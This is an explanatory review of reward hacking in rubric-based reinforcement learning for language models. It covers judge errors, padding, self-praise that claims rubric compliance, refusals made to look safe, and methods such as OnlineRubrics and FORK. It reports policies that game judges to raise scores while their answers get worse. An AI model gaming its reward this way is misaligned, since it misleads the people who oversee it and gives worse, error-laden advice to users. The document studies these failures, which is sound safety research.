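# Dynamic rubrics and negative constraints against reward hacking: what they fix and what they leave to detection

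## How rubric rewards work and how models exploit them

In reinforcement learning, a language model repeatedly produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and an algorithm changes the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and each response it produces during training a rollout. When the model uses tools, a rollout includes the whole sequence of actions. Scoring is easy for a sum or a piece of code, because a program can check the result or run tests. Medical advice, research reports and short stories usually have no single right answer to check against.

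A rubric fills that gap. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output, and traces the idea to educational measurement. In the form most relevant here, each criterion is a yes-or-no statement about the response, and a second language model, the judge, decides whether the response meets it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) finds signs of rubric-like criteria in the technical reports on four commercial systems, Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, although the developers document them only in part.

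### One training step

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) describes the basic procedure. Before training, OpenAI models used each medical or scientific question and a reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, weighted by importance. During training, the policy (Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model) answered each prompt 16 times. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, assessed each response against the rubric. Each response received a single numerical reward, and the algorithm used the 16 rewards to update the policy.

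In one variant the judge marked each criterion separately and a fixed formula added up the weights, and in another it read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10. The single rating performed best overall. On HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written criteria, it achieved relative gains of up to 31% over training with a judge that rated answers without a rubric. The advantage of the fixed formula is that anyone can see which criterion earned the reward, and most attempts to stop exploitation work on that formula.

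Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, write it as follows:

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. The score is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula, except that its judge can also give half marks.

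Take a question from Rezaei and colleagues: how can one test for carbon dioxide in a reaction? The usual answer is to bubble the gas through limewater, which turns milky as calcium carbonate forms. Suppose that the rubric has three positive criteria and one negative:

- The response names limewater (+5).
- The response mentions that the limewater turns milky (+3).
- The response attributes the milkiness to calcium carbonate (+2).
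- The response includes information that the question does not call for (−5).

The positive weights sum to 10. A response that meets the three positive criteria and contains nothing superfluous scores 10/10, or 1.0. If it also includes a remark on the solubility of calcium carbonate in acid, the judge should mark the fourth criterion as met too, which lowers the score to (5 + 3 + 2 − 5)/10 = 0.5. A response that contains only irrelevant chemistry scores −0.5. Shao and colleagues report a negative score for one open search model on HealthBench, −13.0 on a scale whose maximum is 100.

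### From scores to updates

The score alone does not determine whether a response becomes more or less likely. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and that most rubric experiments use, what counts is how a response compares with the other responses to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from the response's own reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

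$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

The result, $A_i$, is the advantage. Four responses to the carbon dioxide question might come out like this, with a mean reward of 0.575 and a standard deviation of 0.377:

| Response | Limewater (+5) | Milky (+3) | Calcium carbonate (+2) | Superfluous (−5) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: complete and short | yes | yes | yes | no | 1.0 | +1.13 |
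| B: complete, with padding | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0.5 | −0.20 |
| C: omits the chemistry | yes | yes | no | no | 0.8 | +0.60 |
| D: declines to answer | no | no | no | no | 0.0 | −1.53 |

GRPO assigns a response's advantage to every token (a word or part of a word) in it. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in A and C and lowers that of the tokens in B and D. To keep the change small, clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than a set margin from its value before the update, and a term in the objective penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference model.

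Without the fourth criterion, B would have tied with A at 1.0, and its advantage would have been +0.73. Training would then have made the whole answer more likely, including the padding, because the algorithm cannot distinguish the sentences that earned the reward from the rest.

Because advantages are computed by comparing responses within a group, if all responses to a prompt receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the rubric contributes nothing to the update. This can happen when the policy has mastered the task or when every response exploits the rubric in the same way.

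### Hacks of the judge and hacks of the rubric

Reward hacking means raising the reward used in training without improving, or while lowering, the quality that the reward was meant to measure. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put this into symbols. They treat the judge's score as a sum of three parts, the true quality of the response, the effect of the judge's biases, and random noise:

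$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

Hacking occurs when the average of $B$ rises during training while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ stays level or falls. This definition is clear but hard to apply, because nobody observes $r_{\text{true}}$ in ordinary training. Researchers have to use a substitute, such as a stronger judge, a panel of judges or human experts, so every claim of hacking depends on how well the substitute approximates $r_{\text{true}}$.

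Self-praise is the standard example of how models exploit rubrics. Rezaei and colleagues cite earlier work in which the policy learned to insert sentences such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often led the judge to rate the advice as relevant. Wang and colleagues list other habits that developers have encountered, including a flattering tone and excessive length. Shan and Shao add that the policy may repeat the rubric's own keywords, for instance by stating that it has ensured safety, or trade one criterion for another, for instance by refusing legitimate requests to appear safe. They synthesised their categories from earlier literature and distinguish them from the better-established finding that heavy optimisation against an imperfect reward degrades quality.

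*OPD Before RL* (2026) documents a behavior similar to self-praise. As training went on, the policy's responses increasingly claimed to satisfy the rubric even when they lacked the derivation or explanation that the prompt asked for. At step 600, all eight responses received full rubric credit in 41.2% of the prompt groups, so the rubric score in those groups could no longer distinguish a real derivation from a claim to have given one. Other reward terms, such as a length penalty, could still give those responses different rewards.

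In all these cases except the trade between criteria, the judge can wrongly credit a criterion that the response does not meet. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) sorts such errors by their structure. The judge may accept a response that meets only one of a criterion's two requirements, infer a claim that the response never makes, or accept a passage on the right topic in place of the specific statement that the criterion requires. A response that stays vaguely on topic can therefore earn credit from a lenient judge without self-praise or any other visible trick.

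Padding, by contrast, can go unpenalized even when the judge makes no mistake. Rezaei and colleagues' rubric for the carbon dioxide question has only one criterion, worth 9 points, for mentioning that limewater turns milky. The short answer and the padded one both earn full marks because no criterion penalizes superfluous material. Copying is at least partly the same kind of problem. Shao and colleagues observed that a policy can copy text word for word from the pages it retrieves to raise its citation precision, a measure of whether the cited sources support the claims. A copied sentence does match its source, so the measure scores it correctly, but the reader gets a series of quotations instead of a synthesis.

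Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish hacking the judge, in which the judge credits criteria that the response doesn't meet, from hacking the rubric, in which the response meets the criteria but is worse. Researchers can test for the first by having stronger judges apply the same rubric to the same responses and seeing whether the score drops. They can test for the second by having judges compare responses from before and after training without seeing the rubric. A better judge remedies only the first kind. The team's experiments on medical and scientific questions found both.

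*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a clear case of a hacked rubric in clinical consultation. Rubric training raised coverage of the listed content by five points, but the appropriateness of the answers, assessed with criteria from physicians, fell by 28 points to less than half of the untrained model's level. The same judge scored both, so the gap is hard to attribute to the judge. The pattern recurred at two model sizes and in every repetition of the training. Two other model judges, who saw the answers without any rubric, also preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all of them. These preferences are still only models' opinions, but they agree with the results from the physicians' criteria.

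### Prohibitions, changing rubrics and detection

An obvious fix for the padding example is to add the missing prohibition to the rubric as a negative constraint. This is a criterion that lowers the reward when a specified unwanted behaviour appears. It can be a penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount (like the −5 above), or a veto, which sets the whole reward to zero however good the rest of the response is. *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for training models that answer questions about images, has something close to a veto, because a confirmed violation cancels the credit for both the final answer and the positive criteria.

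Prohibitions also differ in wording, which can cause confusion when comparing papers. A criterion with a negative weight describes the fault ("Is overly verbose"), so a response that meets it loses points. Gunjal and colleagues word their "pitfall" criteria as something to achieve, such as "The response avoids misinformation", and give them a positive weight of 0.9. A faulty response then earns no points for that criterion, but it doesn't lose any either.

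Rewording the fourth criterion of the example in this way, with a weight of +5, raises the maximum to 15 points. Responses A to D then score 1.00, 0.67, 0.87 and 0.33. Response D, which declines to answer, now earns a third of the points because it contains nothing superfluous. But the advantages do not change, because each new score is two thirds of the old one plus one third, and GRPO removes both the shift and the scaling when it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Mahmoud and colleagues' formula has the same effect without rewording, since it credits a response for every fault the judge does not find and divides by the sum of the weights' absolute values.

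So under plain GRPO, the choice between positive and negative wording doesn't change the arithmetic. It matters once training adds other rewards to the rubric score. It also matters for judging, because "met" means that a fault is present under the negative wording and absent under the positive wording. Mahmoud and colleagues include two worked examples in the judge's instructions to explain that a concise answer does not meet the criterion "Is overly verbose". In their tests, the weaker judges' errors were also mostly criteria wrongly marked as met. If this bias carries over to criteria about faults, such a judge will report faults that aren't there under the negative wording and miss real ones under the positive wording.

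A static rubric stays fixed throughout training, so it can cover only the faults that its writer foresaw. Rezaei and colleagues note that such rubrics tend to focus more on what an ideal response contains than on what it should avoid, and that some faults may become visible only when they arise in rollouts. In a dynamic rubric, a developer or a program adds, drops or resamples criteria during training. *CARE* (2026) compares this with the older practice of collecting fresh human feedback during training to update a learned reward model. It distinguishes two repairs, rewriting a criterion that has a loophole and adding a constraint against a behaviour that no criterion covers.

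Some methods change the rubric without first observing a hack. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at every step, so that the policy never optimises the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* repairs defects in the rubric before reinforcement learning begins.

Detection means finding out from rollouts whether a hack is present, what it is and when it began. A hack's onset is the training step at which it begins to spread and the reward begins to diverge from quality. Wang and colleagues treat detection as a separate task that uses only the training step, prompt, response and score for each rollout.

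Detection should be kept apart from prevention because the two start from different knowledge. To prevent a known hack, a developer can describe it in a sentence and have the judge look for it in one response at a time. In *OPD Before RL*, a keyword search flagged responses that claimed to be correct, and a judge then regraded them and had to quote the text that supported each mark. The keyword search worked because the researchers already knew which phrases to look for.

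An unknown hack has no known phrase to look for. The training reward rises whether the model is improving or hacking, and a single rollout may look harmless. When one answer calls its own advice relevant, it is a quirk of style, but it is a hack if most answers do so several hundred steps later. Seeing that change requires comparing many rollouts without yet knowing what to compare. A veto on self-praise, even when strictly enforced, does not stop padding from spreading. A detector that correctly reports the padding does not change the policy until a developer stops the run or alters the reward.

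In many dynamic rubrics, the same language model reads recent rollouts and writes new criteria based on what it finds. If the policy improves, this process has helped overall, but the improvement doesn't show how many hacks the rubric-writing model failed to recognise.

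## A fixed rubric with few prohibitions: the Scale AI study of medical and science training

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and evaluations, reported the effects of training a model for hundreds of steps against a fixed rubric. They trained each model with one judge and evaluated it with three others, both with and without the rubric.

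### Four runs and a panel

In the main runs, the team trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO on medical or scientific questions from RubricHub, a public dataset with rubrics written by language models. They did one run in each domain with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The other training settings were the same in all four runs: 16 responses per prompt, at most 2,000 tokens per response, and five passes through the data. The policy saw only the question, not the rubric given to the judge.

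The three evaluators were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They come from different companies, which reduces the influence of any one developer's quirks, and their verdicts were never part of the reward.

"Weak" and "strong" describe how closely a judge agrees with this panel. Before training, the team had candidate judges grade the untrained model's responses to 1,000 prompts per domain. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both domains. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science. It wrongly gave credit on 10.3% of the medical criteria and 19.8% of the scientific ones, but wrongly withheld it on only 6.8% and 4.4%.

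A 10% error rate can inflate the reward substantially, because by the panel's count the untrained model earned only about a quarter of the available medical reward. If a response meets 25 of 100 criteria and the judge credits ten more by mistake, 10 of its 35 credits (29%) are unearned before training has begun.

### Credit that the panel refuses

To follow these unearned credits through training, the team divided each run into windows and looked at the criteria that the training judge newly credited in each window. The exploitation rate is the share of new credits that the panel unanimously rejects:

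$$E = P(\text{all three panel judges reject} \mid \text{training judge newly credits})$$

If the judge credits 20 criteria that it had not credited before, and all three panel judges reject 13 of them, the rate is 65%. With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to about 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

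A model can still be improving when its exploitation rate is high, because the remaining new credits may be real gains. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The training reward didn't show this decline and was highest at the final checkpoint.

HealthBench scores, graded by a separate judge, followed a similar course. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. The weak-judge policy still finished above the untrained model on both measures, but its scores fell overall during the second half of training.

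The team repeated the medical run with the weak judge on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel judged that these larger models met more criteria, but their exploitation rates also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The team then asked what the judge had overlooked. For each wrongly credited criterion, GPT-5.4 received the verdicts and explanations of both sides and wrote one sentence on the structure of the error, leaving out the subject matter. A smaller model sorted the sentences into three families with two types each. The carbon dioxide question can illustrate them:

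| Family | What the judge fails to enforce | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for compound criteria | Both of two joint requirements | The criterion requires limewater and the colour change, and the response gives only limewater |
| | The full number of items | The criterion requires three properties of the gas, and the response gives two |
| Implicit content treated as explicit | A claim that the response must state | The judge infers that calcium carbonate forms, although the response never mentions it |
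| | A required reason or qualification | The response recommends limewater without the required explanation of why it works |
| Imprecise matching | The exact concept | The response names calcium hydroxide where the criterion asks for calcium carbonate |
| | The specific claim, as opposed to the topic | The response discusses gas tests in general |

One recurring error was giving partial credit, even though the grading instructions said to count a criterion with several requirements as met only if the response met all of them. Telling a weak judge to be strict therefore wasn't enough to prevent the error. The responses in *OPD Before RL* that announced their own compliance exploited a related weakness. Wang and colleagues, who use an agent to search rollouts for where a hack begins, object that the Scale AI account does not explain what makes judges vulnerable to such errors.

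All of this depends on the panel being right more often than the training judge. The team tested this against the judgments of medical and scientific experts, who had marked about 3,200 response-criterion pairs in each domain as pass or fail. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally and has a maximum of 100. The panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

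But GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, about as well as the panel, so there is little reason in these data to assume that the panel is right when the two disagree. Some of the 15–28% exploitation measured under the strong judge may therefore be ordinary disagreement between competent graders. The rise under the weak judge is harder to explain this way, because a constant level of disagreement would not produce it.

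### A stopping signal from the policy itself

The exploitation rate requires three expensive models to regrade the rollouts, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a signal that would show when to stop training and would not need an outside judge. Their self-internalization gap compares what the policy writes when given the rubric with what it is likely to write without it.

At a given checkpoint, the team puts the criteria into the policy's instructions and has it write responses that follow them closely without mentioning them. The same policy then computes how probable these responses are in two settings, once with the rubric in view and once with only the question. The gap is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

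$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{prompt}} - \ell_{\text{cond}}$$

Suppose the rubric-guided responses have an average log-probability of −0.5 per token when the prompt includes the rubric and −0.9 when it contains only the question. The gap is −0.4. If the second figure rises to −0.7 later in training and the first stays the same, the gap narrows to −0.2. The policy has then become more likely to write the rubric-guided responses when given only the question.

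The method needs no judge because both numbers come from the policy's own probabilities. It does assume that the rubric-guided responses remain good throughout. If they declined towards the quality of the ordinary ones, the gap would also close, but for the wrong reason. The team had the panel grade them at ten checkpoints of each weak-judge run, and the scores stayed stable, averaging 0.81 in medicine and 0.67 in science.

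The untrained model already scored 0.75 in medicine when it could read the rubric, about twice the best score it reached through reinforcement learning without seeing the rubric. It could therefore meet much of the rubric from the start.

The gap tracked the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97 in the four main runs. For the medical runs with the weak judge, the team reports that the gap peaked at the same step as the panel's reward for the 7B and 14B policies (steps 250 and 200). For the 32B policy, it peaked 75 steps earlier, at step 325 instead of 400. Stopping where the gap peaked left the panel's reward at most 0.13% below its peak, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping where the training reward peaked. The exact steps are not very reliable, since the panel's reward for the 7B policy was almost identical at steps 250 and 350.

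The runs with the weak judge count against another possible explanation, that the gap closed because responses grew longer and contained more stock phrases that are easy to predict. Responses grew the most in these runs, to 4.1 times the original length in medicine and 2.4 times in science, yet the gap stopped narrowing and began to widen again.

A later Scale AI paper, *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), uses the same contrast for training. The model that sees the rubric is the teacher, and the model without it learns to match the teacher's probabilities token by token. In medicine and science, this method satisfied rubrics about as well as GRPO with a judge, although GRPO with a stronger judge did better in some settings.

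The gap measures how close the policy has come to answers written for the rubric, so it cannot detect a fault that the rubric leaves out. In both runs with the strong judge, the gap and the panel's reward peaked near the final checkpoint, which would have been a reason to keep training. Judges who compared the answers without the rubric reached the opposite conclusion about those checkpoints.

### Accurate grading, worse answers

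The team used 500 prompts to compare the untrained model with the final medical model trained with the strong judge. The three panel models judged each pair of responses twice, once with the rubric and once without it. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

Among the 432 prompts on which judging with the rubric and judging without it each produced a majority winner, the two methods agreed only 27.8% of the time. In 304 cases, the judges chose the trained model when they used the rubric and the untrained model when they didn't. Applying the rubric better could not have removed this conflict, because the same models judged both ways.

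The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and gave an overall score:

| Dimension | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. The direction was the same for all three judges, and training with a strong judge reduced the declines but did not prevent them. The overall score fell by 2.26 points in medicine with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, and by 1.65 and 0.31 respectively in science. Even in the science run with the strong judge, where the decline was smallest, the trained model won only 37.6% of the rubric-free comparisons.

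*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same base model and dataset but a different judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. After standard rubric training, the model won only 3.1% of comparisons with the untrained model in medicine and 38.6% in science.

When asked whether allergies cause coughing, for example, the trained model gave a reasonable reply, signed off with "Stay well!" and the name Qwen, and then answered the question again several times. In a physics problem, it correctly calculated the work done around a circle as 2π, then added a verification step claiming that the force field was conservative, which would have made the work zero. The second example helps explain how correctness can fall along with conciseness, since each unnecessary passage can introduce a new error.

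However, the rubric-free verdicts deserve somewhat less weight because Mahmoud and colleagues instructed the judges to count false claims and to rank a short, accurate answer above a long list with several errors. That standard is defensible for medical advice but not neutral, and it applies directly to the kind of answer that rubric training produces. The comparison with experts doesn't address this problem, because it covered verdicts on single criteria and not overall preferences.

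Results from Ryu and colleagues show how much the instructions can matter. One of their experimental models won 20.7% of medical comparisons with the untrained model under Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, and 88.6% under instructions taken from Rezaei and colleagues. Ryu and colleagues did not report how the standard rubric reward performs under the second set, so their results don't directly test the original finding.

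The choice of judge can matter as much. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judge models compared science answers without a rubric. When ties and inconsistent verdicts are excluded, one judge preferred the untrained model's answers in 1.2% of cases and the other in 90.3%. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model, in line with the Scale AI panel. For creative and other writing, both almost always preferred the trained model. The reversal therefore seems well supported in medicine, uncertain in science, and absent in writing.

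It is also milder on HealthBench, whose questions and rubrics the same medical model had not seen in training. There the model lost only 0.24 points overall, and the two methods of judging agreed on 58.5% of decided prompts, about twice the rate on the original questions.

### What the rubrics reward

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the cause in the rubrics. They had a language model classify all 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts by what the judge has to check. Presence-based criteria, which reward a response for containing something, held 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which require a response to be free of something, such as errors or invented details, held 8.6%.

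| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that should appear | 70.6% | 24.1% | 38.5% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Freedom from errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Other things to avoid | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The criteria for disclaimers alone carried almost as much weight as all the absence-based criteria together. Scores on them also improved the most, as expected, since a model can append a disclaimer to any medical answer. Safety ratings from judges who did not use the rubric still fell slightly, so the added disclaimers did not make the answers safer in their view.

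The imbalance arises partly because a rubric writer can list the facts that a good answer should contain, but not all the ways an answer can be misleading, bloated, overconfident or subtly false. The writer can take positive criteria from a good answer, but has no comparable source for the faults that a future policy will develop. HealthBench's rubrics are better balanced but still put 76.1% of their weight on presence and 22.5% on absence.

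A general criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" covers every possible error in one sentence, but the judge must check each claim in the answer to apply it, which is harder than checking whether a particular fact appears. The rubrics did contain such criteria, but they carried only 3.6% of the weight, and the share of them that answers met barely rose.

The responses changed as this imbalance would lead one to expect. In the medical run with the strong judge, their average length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of factual claims rose with it, including incorrect ones. To rule out that differences between easy and hard questions produced the pattern, the team subtracted each prompt's own average over the course of training:

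$$\tilde{x}_{i,t} = x_{i,t} - \bar{x}_i$$

Here $x_{i,t}$ is, for instance, the length of the response to prompt $i$ at checkpoint $t$, and $\bar{x}_i$ is its average over all checkpoints. Subtracting this average leaves the change within each prompt as training proceeds. Presence-based satisfaction then correlated with length at 0.53, with the number of claims at 0.44 and with the number of incorrect claims at 0.20. Absence-based satisfaction had correlations close to zero with length and with the number of claims.

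Presence-based satisfaction had no correlation (−0.01) with the error rate, the share of claims that are wrong. On this evidence, answers that satisfied more of the rubric contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims, but each error can still harm a patient who acts on it.

### Testing the explanation

These correlations fit the idea that missing prohibitions cause the decline, but they do not establish it. Length, coverage and errors all rise during training, and a common cause could drive all three. The team also trained each configuration only once, so their confidence intervals account for the choice of evaluation prompts but not for chance differences between training runs. They proposed intervening directly by giving absence-based criteria more weight, adding targeted negative criteria or updating the rubric during training.

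Ryu and colleagues have since tried close equivalents of all three. For the first, a language model raised the weights of the absence-based criteria. For the second, they added two general criteria to every rubric, one requiring that every part of the answer be needed and one requiring that every claim be correct. For the third, they used the method of Rezaei and colleagues, which writes new criteria at each training step. They compared these with a reward of their own, FORK, on medical questions:

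| Training reward | Preferred to the untrained model | Rubric coverage | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rubric | 3.1% | 35.7% | 9,195 |
| More weight on absence | 8.5% | 36.4% | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria | 4.3% | 37.6% | 8,457 |
| Criteria added during training | 10.6% | 38.7% | 8,736 |
| FORK | 68.0% | 32.5% | 3,533 |

The untrained model covered 22.6% of the rubric in 2,432 characters. None of the first three changes brought the trained model close to that concision. The two general criteria did not help the model meet the absence-based criteria either. It met 34.0% of them after this training, compared with 40.4% before any training and 37.2% after training with the standard rubric.

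The way the reward is calculated may explain this. Two more criteria carry little weight among some two dozen others. A yes-or-no verdict on a whole answer also gives the policy no credit for removing one needless sentence out of fifty, and it has no effect when every response to a prompt is padded.

FORK attaches a cost to each sentence. A language model splits the answer into units of about one sentence and works out which units help to meet which criteria. Every criterion has one credit to distribute, which the units that address it share equally, so repetition dilutes the credit. A unit counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the judge sets for the answer. Precision $P$ is the share of units that are both necessary and factually correct. The reward combines it with rubric coverage $R$, in the simplest version as their harmonic mean:

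$$r = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

An answer with coverage of 0.9 and precision of 0.2 receives a reward of 0.33, while one with 0.7 on both receives 0.7. Padding therefore lowers the reward even without a criterion against it. A version that weights coverage somewhat more heavily matched the standard reward's coverage (35.8%) with answers less than half as long.

This supports the view that the standard reward fails because it doesn't penalize superfluous content. It gives less support to the narrower idea that adding a few prohibitions would fix that reward. Part of FORK's success may come from the test, since FORK's reward and the rubric-free judge's instructions both favour concise and correct answers. FORK also uses the rubric to determine what is necessary, so a useful warning that no criterion mentions counts as padding.

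*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers a rival explanation, which attributes the problem to adding up separate points for each criterion. A response can then miss the one decision that matters and regain the points with minor advice. The paper tested this by keeping the medical criteria word for word and changing only how the judge combined them. Ordinary rubric training had lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. It rose to 34.9 when criteria had to be met together in groups, and to 36.7 when the judge read the whole list and gave a single score.

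The criteria included a penalty for needless tests, but reweighting them left appropriateness at 25.3, and a shorter response limit brought it only to 27.1. Reweighting also did poorly in the FORK comparison. But even the best way of combining the criteria left the model far below its level before training, and in science, regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points.

The paper also has more direct evidence of the incentive than a correlation. The researchers added correct, relevant material that no criterion required to the untrained model's answers. The rubric reward rose by 22.7 points in medicine and 10.8 in science, while the answers' scores for avoiding redundancy fell by 25 to 38 points across the domains tested. The incentive to pad therefore existed before training, and a developer could have found it then by editing a few hundred answers.

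## Adding criteria by comparing responses: OnlineRubrics

OnlineRubrics is the only change Ryu and colleagues tested that adds criteria during training. Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI published it in October 2025, seven months before the company's study of fixed rubrics. The method keeps a rubric written in advance. At each training step, a language model compares responses and writes criteria for differences that the rubric doesn't cover.

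### From a pair of responses to a new criterion

For each prompt, a training step runs as follows:

1. The current policy answers the prompt several times, and so does a second model, the control policy.
2. A language model called the extractor (OpenAI's o3-mini in the experiments) reads the existing rubric and one response from each policy. It lists the differences that the rubric does not cover and turns them into weighted criteria, or returns an empty list.
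3. The extractor does this for eight pairs.
4. Another model call merges the duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
5. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scores the current policy's responses against the original rubric plus the new criteria, and GRPO updates the policy as usual.

The new criteria therefore affect the responses that prompted them. But the published algorithm starts every step with an empty list of new criteria, so when a prompt comes up in the next pass through the data, the extractor has to find the same fault again. DR Tulu instead keeps its new criteria in a buffer.

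Rezaei and colleagues use pairs of responses because they found that models identify new criteria more easily from a contrast than from a single response. They compared this method with a baseline that gave the extractor one response at a time, and the baseline did worse on most measures. But those single responses came from the initial model, so the extractor was never given the current policy's responses. The test therefore can't separate the benefit of comparing two responses from the benefit of using current rollouts.

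The control policy can be either the initial model or the policy from the previous step. The initial model stays fixed, so comparing the current policy with it can show whatever training has changed so far. The policy from the previous step is almost identical to the current one, so most differences between their responses come from random variation in sampling.

The instructions tell the extractor to look for reward hacking, which they describe as following the letter of the rubric and not its spirit. They also warn of responses that switch language in ways that might confuse the judge. Every new criterion must be based on one of the two responses, not on the extractor's own knowledge, and must have a positive weight. A prohibition is therefore worded as something to satisfy, such as "The response avoids over-specification and over-enumeration." A judge that marks criteria as met too readily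 will then overlook the fault.

### What Proposition 1 bounds

Rezaei and colleagues motivate the method with a short theorem. They assume that the true quality $U$ of a response $o$ to a prompt $x$ is a weighted sum over a complete set of yes-or-no criteria. Some of these are explicit, meaning that the rubric contains them ($E$), and the rest are implicit ($I$):

$$U(x,o) = w_E^{\top} f_E(x,o) + w_I^{\top} f_I(x,o)$$

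Here $f$ records which criteria the response meets and $w$ holds their weights. The training reward $R$ contains only the first term. Proposition 1 concerns the gradient, the direction and size of the change that a reward makes to the policy's parameters. It limits the distance between the gradient $g_U$ under the true reward and the gradient $g_R$ under the rubric:

$$\|g_U - g_R\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2\right]}\;\,\|w_I\|_1$$

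The first factor measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters. The second is the total weight of the missing criteria, ignoring signs. For any response, the two rewards differ by the weights of the missing criteria that it meets, so the difference cannot exceed the total missing weight. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality extends this limit to the gradients. If the carbon dioxide rubric lacks only its −5 criterion for superfluous material, the missing weight is 5, and adding the criterion reduces it to zero.

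This is an upper limit, and lowering it doesn't always reduce the error. Suppose a rubric lacks two criteria, +2 for a useful caveat and −2 for padding, and every response with the caveat is also padded. The omissions cancel out, so the gradient is correct even though the missing weight in the bound is 4. Adding only the caveat criterion halves that weight but introduces an error, because training then rewards the padded responses.

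The proposition also assumes that the judge applies every criterion correctly. Rezaei and colleagues had people grade responses to 500 prompts from each of their two datasets and compared candidate judges' grades with the human ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judges averaged 0.811 on general prompts and 0.768 on expert ones. Mahmoud and colleagues later showed that a policy can learn to exploit a judge's errors, which the bound does not account for.

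The last assumption is that the new criteria belong to the true set. An invalid criterion with weight $v$ can push the training reward up to $v$ points further from the true reward. This could easily happen. Rezaei and colleagues' own example of a good quality that a rubric might overlook is the statement that the limewater reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion based on that statement would reward a mistake.

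The paper also gives sample criteria for a question about making a ring-shaped hydrocarbon from glyoxal. For the variant that uses the previous policy, all but one of the criteria are about protecting neurons. This may only be an error in preparing the example, but the deduplication step could not have removed the unrelated criteria, because its instructions forbid dropping any criterion that isn't redundant.

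Later methods test new criteria before relying on them. *EvoRubric* (2026) uses a frozen model to check whether each criterion is valid. It also measures whether the criterion separates the responses and whether separately generated sets of criteria agree. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) compares whole rubrics on synthetic pairs of responses and tries to discourage unnecessary criteria. It acknowledges that the model making the comparison may misjudge responses whose quality it cannot verify, such as complex code.

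Even if all the proposition's assumptions hold, we can infer little about hacking from it. A fault that never occurs in rollouts adds as much to the missing weight as one that the policy commits in every response. The bound covers the error of a single update and doesn't show which omission the policy will learn to exploit.

### Gains on benchmarks

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for three passes over two datasets with human-written rubrics. The general dataset had 1,500 training prompts and about 10 criteria per prompt. The expert dataset had 1,864 problems in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics, with about 18 criteria each.

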